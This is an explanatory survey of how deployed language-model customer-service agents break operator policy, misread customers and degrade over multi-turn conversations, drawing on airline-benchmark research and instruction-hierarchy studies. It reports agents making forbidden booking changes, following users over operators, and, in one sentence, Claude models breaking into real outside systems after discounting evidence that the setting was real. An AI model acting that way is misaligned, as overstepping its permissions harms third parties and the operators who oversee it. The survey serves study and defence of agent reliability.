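# How deployed language-model agents depart from their scripts in conversation, and how the rate is estimated

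## What an agent's script is and what counts as leaving it

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Many companies now use these models to deal with customers. An *agent* is a model that talks with people and can also act through software tools, for example by issuing a refund. The *operator* is the company that deploys the agent and writes its instructions, and the *policy* is the operator's rules on what the agent may promise, refuse or do. The agent's *script* consists of the policy and the steps and situations that the operator planned for and tested.

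Most conversations follow the script. In some, mostly ones nobody planned for, the agent misunderstands the customer, breaks a rule or makes something up, such as a refund policy the company never had. To measure how often this happens, operators first have to define a departure, and the definition depends partly on how the model is given its rules.

Research on the question leans heavily on one invented airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote a policy for it, gave an agent tools to look up, change and cancel bookings, and had a second language model play the customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) still uses a version of that policy as the agent's instructions. Cut down to four rules, it comes to this:

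1. The agent may not change a basic economy booking.
2. The agent may upgrade the cabin class of any booking.
3. Customers may cancel free of charge within 24 hours of booking.
4. Anything else goes to a human.

The fourth rule simplifies the original the most. In the original, the agent hands over only requests outside the scope of its actions.

### How a model reads a rule

Older customer-service chatbots follow a decision tree. The software matches the customer's words to a keyword or menu choice, follows the branch, and prints the line an employee wrote for it. Inside Retail describes such systems as predictable but limited. The chatbot may print a wrong or outdated line, but it can print only lines that someone wrote, so a manager could read every possible output before launch.

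No such list exists for a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The context is everything the model has as input: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools, and the part of the reply already written. Software draws one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the calculation. The model also acts by generating text this way. To cancel a booking, it writes a short structured text naming the cancellation tool and the booking number, and the surrounding software runs that tool.

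The operator's instructions come at the start of this text, in the *system prompt*, and work by changing the scores. Wording alone cannot remove an option, because the exponential of a finite score is always above zero. As an invented example, suppose that without any rule a model would be equally likely to grant or refuse a request to move a basic economy flight, and that rule one lowers the score for granting it by 7 relative to refusing. The odds of granting it would fall by a factor of about 1,100, but the model would still make about 900 forbidden changes in a million such requests.

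Operators can set the software to discard improbable tokens, or to take the highest-scoring token every time (a setting called temperature zero). Both settings remove options by rank, without regard to the policy. If the forbidden action scores highest in some odd conversation, temperature zero selects it. Temperature zero also does not make an agent consistent in practice. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran the airline tasks five times each at temperature zero with gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. The model succeeded in 29.6% of conversations, but it succeeded all five times on only 8% of the tasks. The two figures would have been equal if every run of a task had gone the same way.

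How much the policy text improves an agent's performance depends on the model and the task. Yao and colleagues deleted it from the agent's instructions and ran their tasks again. On the airline tasks, the success rate of gpt-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while that of the older gpt-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%. In their simulated retail shop, where the rules are closer to common sense, gpt-4o's success rate fell by just 4.4 percentage points. These models are long out of date, and not every failed task involved a broken rule.

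Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the operator asks and the model may or may not comply. Baracaldo accepts that asking guides the model, but considers it a mistake to rely on it when a rule is concrete enough for a deterministic mechanism to enforce.

### Which layers bind

A deployed agent has several layers besides the model. OpenAI's *Building agents* defines an agent by its instructions (what it should do), its guardrails (what it should not do) and its tools (what it can do). An operator who wants to know what the agent *cannot* do needs instead to distinguish the text that the model reads from the software that works the same way whatever the model writes.

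| Layer | In the airline example | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's role, its tone, today's date | No, it is text |
| Policy text | The four rules, usually inside the system prompt | No, it is text |
| Tools | Functions that look up, change or cancel a booking | For actions, yes: an agent without a refund tool cannot pay a refund. It can still promise one |
| Checks in code | A test that rejects a change if the fare is basic economy | Yes, for the tool calls it covers |
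| Handover to a human | A function that transfers the conversation | Only if code triggers it. Otherwise it depends on the model calling the function |

The same rule can be enforced by an agent's tools or only stated in its policy text. In the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues, the exchange tool looks up the order and returns an error unless the shop has already delivered it, so an agent that ignores the rule can't make the exchange. The airline's tools for changing and cancelling flights accept any well-formed request, and the policy text includes a warning that the agent must check the conditions itself. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counted 32 checks in the shop's tools and 18 in the airline's, although the airline's policy is more complicated.

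When an agent's tools don't enforce the rules, breaking them leaves little trace. In the gpt-4o-mini runs, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failures left the booking database in a wrong state without any error message. They then added four gates, small functions that compare a proposed tool call with the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with three times as many conversations showed almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate that checks whether a customer is entitled to cancel. A check in code enforces whatever the programmer wrote, including mistakes, and another of the gates was right in only 5% of its rejections.

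Better models need such checks less, but they still need them. With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, the gates still rejected calls in 43 of 250 conversations, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Some of those rejections may have been false alarms, and Reddy and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because the run was smaller and was not repeated.

A gate also needs accurate facts. If it accepted the model's statement that the customer had confirmed, it would let the model proceed even when that statement was wrong. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) therefore takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the model's claims. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action.

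In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) translated the enforceable parts of three such policies into 45 formal rules and tested five Qwen models with and without a guard that enforced them. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls without the guard and none with it. Yet a grading model that compared the agents' actions with the full written policy flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags may be the grading model's errors. The grading model also considered requirements that the formal rules leave out, which the guard could not enforce.

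An agent's speech is harder to control than its actions. A check on tool calls does not stop the agent from promising a refund in conversation. Code can block a list of forbidden words with certainty, as Baracaldo points out, but a vaguer rule, such as one against hateful speech, needs another model to apply it, which makes enforcement probabilistic again. Operators can, however, remove particular steps from the model's control. Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns* gives the example of Vivint, a home-security company whose agents did not reliably send out satisfaction surveys. Salesforce, which supplied the system, made ordinary software trigger the surveys instead.

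### Sorting the departures

*Unapproved behaviour* is anything the agent says or does that the operator's policy forbids, or that the operator would not have allowed if asked. Moving a basic economy passenger to a later flight is a clear example. An *edge case* is a situation that is rare in real traffic and that the script does not clearly cover. For example, a customer who booked 23 hours ago might ask for a free cancellation after the flight has left, and rule three does not mention flights that have already departed.

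*Context misreading* means acting on a mistaken belief about what the customer wants, what has been said or the facts. For example, a customer with two bookings asks to cancel "the Denver trip", and the agent cancels the flight home from Denver when the customer meant the flight there. *Improvisation* is a reply or action the agent makes up where the script gives none. If a customer mentions travelling to a funeral, most airlines would welcome the agent offering condolences, but not a discount.

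These terms overlap because they describe different things. An edge case is a kind of situation, a misreading is a cause, and improvisation is a way of arriving at a reply. Only "unapproved behaviour" is a judgement, and making it requires answering three questions separately: did the agent break a written rule, did it act where no rule existed, and would the operator have approved?

A broken rule can be harmless. Suppose a customer asks where to find a pharmacy in the terminal and the agent answers correctly. Rule four required the agent to bring in a human, though few airlines would mind that it didn't. The answer still counts as unapproved behaviour because the policy forbids it, and the sensible remedy is to rewrite the rule. A good outcome can also hide a breach. Yao and colleagues note that an agent may process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which their policy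 requires, and still leave the database in the correct state, so their automatic scoring would pass the conversation.

The rules do not settle every request. Suppose a basic economy customer asks to upgrade to economy and then change the flight. Rule two permits the upgrade, but it is unclear whether rule one still applies afterwards. Cao found this gap in the full airline policy, and found that some agents attempt both steps while others refuse. Asking what the operator would have approved does not always help. When the benchmark's maintainers revised its tasks, they allowed upgrading and then changing the flight in one task and ruled it out in another. The *grader* (the person, program or model that decides whether a conversation contains unapproved behaviour) may have to decide on behalf of an operator who never considered the question.

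### The case of Olive

In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, one of Australia's largest supermarket chains, reported strange phone calls with its assistant, Olive. Wilson reports in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* that Olive would ask for a caller's date of birth and then say its mother was born in the same year. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* quotes a customer who heard about an uncle who "was one of the 1st ever fuel cells."

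Woolworths said that an employee had written Olive's birthday responses several years earlier to make it more personable, and that the company had now removed them. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) suggests that something that looked like a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree. The episode looked like the work of an uncontrolled language model, and parts of the trade press took it that way. Roche (2026), in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, treated it as a generative AI safety issue, and Inside Retail drew a lesson from it about the structural risks of generative interfaces.

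If that is right, Olive was following its script. The lines broke no rule and were not improvised, but they were still in use after the taste of whoever wrote them had changed. This account relies on the company's statement, which covers only the birthday responses. It does not address one customer's description of Olive insisting that it was a real person.

Olive was a mixed system. Woolworths told Wilson that it uses pre-programmed scripts for some responses, and one of the company's suppliers had advertised that Google's AI ran Olive's voice. Testers also caught Olive giving wrong prices, which Mint reports were probably caused by a language model without a firm connection to current price data. So the two odd outputs, noticed in the same weeks, probably had unrelated causes and needed separate repairs. An investigator could not have told them apart from a transcript alone and would have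 needed the system's logs, or at least a list of its pre-written lines.

### Why rare departures matter

The *failure rate* is the share of conversations, from a stated population, that contain unapproved behaviour. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an operator who tests the agent on 500 conversations has a 95% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 500). Even a trial of 10,000 would miss it more than one time in three. Over a million conversations, the fault would occur about 100 times. A trial that finds no faults sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but for 500 conversations that limit is far above 1 in 10,000.

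The airline benchmark has 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues ran 250 conversations for each main comparison. Tests of this size provide good evidence about common faults but almost none about rare ones.

A failure can be rare because the situation seldom arises or because the agent seldom gets it wrong. If 1 customer in 2,000 asks to cancel a flight that has already left, and the agent wrongly agrees one time in five, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester who thought of that request and tried it 20 times would have about a 99% chance of catching the fault, but would learn only how often the agent wrongly agrees. To calculate the failure rate in real traffic, the tester would also need to know how often customers make the request, and the operator may not have that number for a situation nobody planned for.

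## Misreading what the customer means

An agent can follow every rule in its policy and still do the wrong thing because it misunderstood the request. Checks in code seldom catch such mistakes because they compare an action with the rules, and the rules may well allow a cancellation even when the agent has chosen the wrong flight.

### How a guess becomes part of the conversation

Suppose a customer booked two flights to Denver this morning, one for March and one for May, and writes, "I need to cancel my Denver flight." The customer doesn't specify which one. The agent looks up both bookings and picks the March flight, perhaps because customers who cancel usually mean their next trip. It replies that it can cancel the 3 March flight free of charge, and asks whether to send the confirmation to the address on file. The customer answers, "Yes, that address is fine. The wedding in May is off,"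 suggesting that they meant the May flight.

The agent now has the missing fact. But the conversation also contains the agent's sentence about the March flight, followed immediately by a "yes", and the agent cancels that flight. Rule three permits the cancellation because the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, so a check in code would allow it.

The guess carries so much weight because the agent's own earlier replies are part of the model's context. The text shows who wrote each message, but nothing in it marks "the flight on 3 March" as a guess. The phrase makes further sentences about the March flight more probable, much as a statement from the customer would. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the effect as an inequality:

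p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

Here U is everything the customer has written so far and A is the agent's earlier replies. On average, the model would be more likely to answer correctly without its earlier replies in view. The inequality applies to requests that a user reveals bit by bit, and it does not hold in every conversation. If the agent had listed both flights and the customer had replied "the second one", the agent would have needed its own list to interpret the reply.

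An agent can also be mistaken about its whole situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Their instructions had described the setting as a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that it was real.

### The Lost in Conversation experiment

People often leave things out at first. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study whose participants had a complete instruction to pass on through a chat window and passed on all of it only 34% of the time. To measure how much this hurts a model's performance, Laban and colleagues split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants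 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

A second model played the user. At each turn it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so it could answer if the tested model asked about melting. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, turning a request into tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models, ran each instruction ten times in each format, and collected more than 200,000 conversations.

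Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces across several messages. Scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score. On the tool-call task, the closest of the six to an agent's work, GPT-4o fell from 96.1 to 65.0 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

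These figures can't be used as failure rates for customer service. In most of the tasks, each new piece of information changes the whole answer, as the melting does in the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues also tested two models on translation, giving them two more sentences at each turn, and found no real drop. A customer who adds a bag and then picks a seat is likewise making separate requests, but one who asks for the cheapest flight and then mentions a meeting it must arrive before is adding a condition to the same request. Most of the test conversations were also short, so the drop is different from the gradual drift that can occur in long ones.

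Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts. For each instruction they took the ten scores and computed:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

An agent that always handles the same six of ten requests correctly and always fails the other four averages 60. So does an agent that handles each of the ten correctly six times out of ten. The first has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the second scores 100 on both. Splitting the instructions moved models towards the second pattern: aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. The aptitude measure is generous, since two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100 on a pass-or-fail task. Still, an operator who tries each situation once may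 only see a lucky run.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the whole instruction came in one message. It helped much less when the instruction came in pieces, where unreliability was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. One different word early in a conversation can change how the rest of it goes.

Laban and colleagues also compared several ways of delivering the same facts. The scores below are averages over the code, database, tool-call and maths tasks.

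| How the facts arrive | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the user restated the facts at the end of a conversation than when the user listed the same facts in a single message. The drop probably came from what the model itself had written earlier in the conversation. Forgetting the facts cannot explain it, because the user had just repeated them.

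The timing of the first full answer also supports this. In the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer within the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the model may answer early in the very conversations that would have gone badly anyway.

### Were the simulated users too passive?

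In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis. They argue that a provisional answer that suits a typical user is a rational response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and penalise evasive replies. They blame much of the drop on simulated users who never object to a wrong assumption. A real customer who read "3 March" might well reply that they meant the other one.

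An early guess need not be an error, but the experiment in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* did not penalise guessing. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave each conversation the score of its best answer and ended it as soon as an answer was correct. A model that guessed at every turn therefore had several chances to be right, while a model that received the complete instruction had one. An agent that acts on its guesses lacks this advantage because it may not be able to undo an action such as a cancellation.

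The restatement condition in the table partly tests the complaint about passive users. There, Laban and colleagues had the user tell the model that its earlier answers were wrong, list every requirement again and ask for another try. Few customers would do all of that. The restatement recovered about half of the lost score for GPT-4o and a little less for GPT-4o-mini. Passive users therefore probably account for a good part of the drop, but some of it remains even when the user objects and repeats every requirement.

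How much an objection helps also depends on the model. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied how models respond when users try to correct them in conversations about maths questions (*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*). Some models resisted almost every correction, including appropriate ones, while others readily changed their answers. An agent that readily changes its answers would switch to the May flight when asked, but it might also accept a customer's false claim about when they booked.

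Liu and colleagues did not test users who object. They tested a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites the user's request in full before the assistant answers. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with complete instructions, 48.5% with instructions in pieces, and 72.6% with the mediator's help. They conclude that users leave out information which no model, however large, could reason its way to. That does not fit their own set-up, in which the user has stated every requirement by the last turn. The mediator knew nothing about the request beyond the conversation itself. It also had some general rules, which another model had drawn up from a few examples, and one of the published rules is to use only details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This is close to what Laban and colleagues would have recommended. (Liu and colleagues also report that models of all sizes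 degrade by about 60%. That appears to be the share of the score that the models *kept* in the original experiment.)

Evidence from real people is more limited. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions and follow-ups that patients had actually asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this comparison is less controlled than one that presents the same facts in two different ways. Still, it suggests that the drop is not purely a product of simulated users.

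### What has changed with newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10 to 20%. Laban suspects that losses would be larger with real users, who change their minds.

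*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same kind of test on five models, but scores only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 when instructions came in pieces, and Grok 4.5's fell by 0.164. The much older GPT-4o's fell by 0.193, so the loss shrank by less than a third from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so an operator can't use single-message scores to choose a model for conversations where instructions come in pieces. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

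Giving the model documents to search does not solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several search methods, and models did worse on average with each one when the question came in pieces. This is partly because fragments make poor search terms. An agent that searches the airline's policy for "what about the other one?" is unlikely to find the right page.

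### Removing the turn that went wrong

If the model's own earlier replies cause the failures, an operator could remove them. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the last message again. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of the 595 failed conversations (50.9%) then succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) then failed. Across all tasks, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the model needed its earlier drafts. Filler as long as the original replies had practically the same effect as the single word, so the benefit does not come from shortening the text.

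The rescue rate probably overstates what the edit achieved, since some failures would have succeeded if rerun without it. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their strongest edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. An agent mid-conversation also doesn't have the information to tell whether it is in one of the failures or one of the successes.

Removing one reply at a time is more selective. Li and colleagues tried this by blanking individual replies in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. More than half of all removals changed nothing, and about one in ten did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation did not predict whether it mattered, so a simple rule such as "forget the oldest replies" would not identify the harmful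 ones.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, made a gentler edit to conversations between real users and chatbots, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. They had GPT-5 compare the new answers with those based on the full history, and the new answers were often as good or better. In one of their examples, a user asked for a program that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. With the full history, the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method. Summaries would not have helped with the March flight, though, because "Offered to cancel the flight on 3 March" is an accurate summary that still contains the guess.

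A more precise repair requires the agent to keep a list of what it believes the customer wants. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a customer who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it can now propose is wrong. When the customer rejects a proposal, their system, Loci, gives each recorded requirement a score:

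cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability, after the rejection, that flight x is the one the customer wants, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if flight x meets recorded requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the probability that requirement i rules out the flight the customer wants.

Suppose the assistant has recorded "Tuesday", "nonstop" and "before 6 p.m.", and three flights remain after the rejection. Two are nonstop flights on Tuesday evening, and the third leaves on Tuesday afternoon with one stop. If all three are equally likely, "before 6 p.m." scores 2/3, "nonstop" scores 1/3 and "Tuesday" scores 0. Loci deletes a requirement with a very high score, asks the customer about one with a middling score, and otherwise carries on. In free-form conversations across four domains, it needed 46 to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer after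 a failure.

Loci needs a list of possible answers and, above all, a customer who rejects what the agent proposes. In the Denver example the agent never proposes anything, so the customer learns of the misreading from the confirmation email, when the flight is already gone.

### Asking instead of guessing

Whether an agent should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose it is 90% sure that the customer means the March flight, and that correcting a wrong cancellation costs $300. Guessing then costs $30 on average, while answering a question takes the customer a few seconds. If the customer had only asked about the weather in Denver, guessing the wrong month would do almost no harm. The agent can therefore guess when it is only giving information, but it should ask before it acts, and the question has to include its guess. "Shall I cancel the flight on 3 March and keep the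 one in May?" would have exposed the mistake. The agent asked about the email address instead, so the customer's "yes" did not confirm which flight to cancel.

To ask well, an agent must also notice how much it doesn't know. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems, each with a known number of missing facts, and let models, including GPT-5, request one fact at a time. The models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Many stopped asking before they had enough to determine the answer. Telling them the exact number of missing facts barely helped them pick out the right ones. On the logic problems, models answered correctly once they had every missing fact, so the reasoning itself was not the obstacle.

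Final results can hide this weakness because agents often guess correctly. On an earlier medical benchmark, the same researchers found that a mid-sized model gave the correct answer in roughly 60 to 70% of cases from the incomplete initial information alone. An operator who counts only successful conversations would wrongly conclude that such an agent had asked good questions, though it had asked none.

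Instructions do little to change the habit. Laban and colleagues warned the model in the system prompt that the user would probably reveal the request over several turns, and scores rose by about 1%. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested four stronger measures that leave the model itself unchanged. Two told the model to wait until it had everything it needed. The other two held back premature answers, using either a separate model as judge or a second pass by the same model. The gains were marginal, and in some cases scores fell.

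Training models to wait or ask for missing details works much better. Chen and colleagues trained models on conversations in which that is the right reply to an incomplete request. On maths problems split across several messages, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 55.6%. The same model scored 71.5% when it got the whole problem in one message, so the training recovered only about 40% of the loss. Early answers therefore seem to be one of several causes, although the training also left the model inclined to keep waiting after it had all the facts.

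The next stage trained the model using two copies of itself. One copy received all the pieces of a problem in a single message, while the other received them over a conversation and wrote its own replies along the way. Training then moved the second copy's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the first copy's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Accuracy on problems given in pieces rose to 71.7%, level with the original single-message score. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reached 92 to 100% of single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had most of the ability they failed to show in conversation.

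The smallest model improved but lost 7.6 points of accuracy on single messages, while the others stayed within a few points of their earlier single-message accuracy. After a short extra round of training on 45 to 67 examples, the method also worked for tool calls, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 45.0% to 84.9%. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, and an operator that rents a closed model usually can't train it this way.

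The simulated users in the main tests never changed their minds. Chen and colleagues ran one small trial in which the user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well in that trial as it did with a cooperative user. They did not test customers who change what they want halfway through, such as someone who asks to cancel a flight and then decides to move it.

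## Why agents break rules they have been given

Sometimes an agent understands the customer, has a clear rule in its system prompt, and breaks the rule anyway. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket writes that her father is having surgery and asks to fly two days earlier. The agent looks up the booking and reads the fare correctly, then makes the change even though the first rule in its prompt forbids it.

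Researchers have studied two likely reasons why agents break their rules. One is that the rule competes with other content in the prompt, either many other rules or a customer request that conflicts with it. The other is *drift*, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour as a conversation grows longer.

### Crowded prompts

Real policies are much longer than the four-rule version of the airline's policy. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that the best model tested on AGENTIF fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Hardly any model perfectly followed instructions longer than 6,000 words.

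Researchers have also varied the number of rules on its own, because long prompts differ from short ones in other ways too. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring a particular text under a particular condition. Five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number grew. The rules didn't conflict, the conversations were short, and nobody was trying to trick the models.

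Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a similar test on newer models. Each model had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and each figure below is the share of 160 replies that followed all the rules.

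| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

More rules mean more chances to break one, but that explains only part of this fall. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of its replies. If it had kept following each rule at the same rate, independently of the others, it would have followed all eighty in about 60% of its replies (0.938 to the power of 8), but it never followed all eighty. Eliav also found the collapse when counting only the five fixed rules, so adding rules made the models worse at following the ones they already had.

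Requiring an essay to include dozens of specific words also makes it harder to write. Kutomanov avoided this problem by using meaningless text and rules that each required replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

An airline's agent rarely has to apply eighty rules in one reply, because most rules don't concern most customers. The share of individual rules a model follows is therefore often more informative for an operator than the share of replies that follow every rule. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking models to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored their data for 24 model configurations. With 10 words to include, the models included 92 to 100% of them.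 With 500, the best included 69% and the worst 7%. Most operators set closer to 10 rules than 500, but *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all models had a distinct drop in performance once a prompt had more than 15 requirements.

Crowding probably affects some rules more than others. According to Kutomanov, most of the errors in the business-report test at high densities were omissions. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which Mittal (2026) gave models formatting rules along with increasingly hard tasks. Compliance fell most for requirements that applied at the end of a reply and hardly at all for prohibitions. If the same holds for customer service, a crowded prompt is more likely to make an agent skip asking for confirmation than issue a forbidden refund.

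Changing the format or position of the rules in the prompt does not reliably improve compliance. Eliav wrote the same rules as a Markdown list, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

### When the customer asks for something the operator forbids

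A customer's request is also an instruction, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the operator's rules. Developers therefore train models to give some instructions priority. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text returned by tools. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one.

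Mu and colleagues report that Wallace's team taught this priority with example conversations and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of reply people prefer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls such training the typical way to enforce the hierarchy. The training gives a model only a tendency to favour the operator, and the strength of that tendency varies from model to model. People often compare the hierarchy to privileges on a computer, but an operating system enforces those by blocking programs that lack permission.

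Users often make requests that conflict with an agent's rules without any bad intent. In one test by Mu and colleagues, the system prompt told the assistant to help write sales emails and not to engage with other topics. The user couldn't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asked for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined and offered to help with a sales email, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email to Cook.

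*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a data format) and "answer in plain prose". Each model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the operator's system prompt contained one instruction and the user gave the other, the models followed the operator's instruction in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

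Another test put both instructions in the user's message, where neither had a higher rank, to see which one the models followed. Moving the operator's instruction to the system prompt made three models follow it more often, by as much as 45 percentage points. It made almost no difference for two others. The remaining three, two Llama models and a Qwen model, followed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt.

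Llama 3.1 8B followed the operator least often, but its internal activity just before it began to reply still contained information about the conflict. A simple classifier using that activity predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the instructions and their wording reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also shifted the internal activity in a suitable direction, which raised the rate at which the model followed the operator from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. So at least in this model, a failure to process the rule doesn't fully explain why the model broke it.

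*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between operator and user. On average, the models followed the operator's rule in 84.6% of conflicts and passed 96.6% of control tasks without a conflict. GPT 5.4 followed the rule in 98.3% of conflicts and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. Closed models did better on average than open ones (88.7% against 78.6%), but Gemma 4 31B, an open model much smaller than Qwen 3 235B, reached 95.6%. McCauley and colleagues chose the conflicts to cover different kinds of rule and weighted each kind equally, so these percentages don't measure how often models break rules in real traffic.

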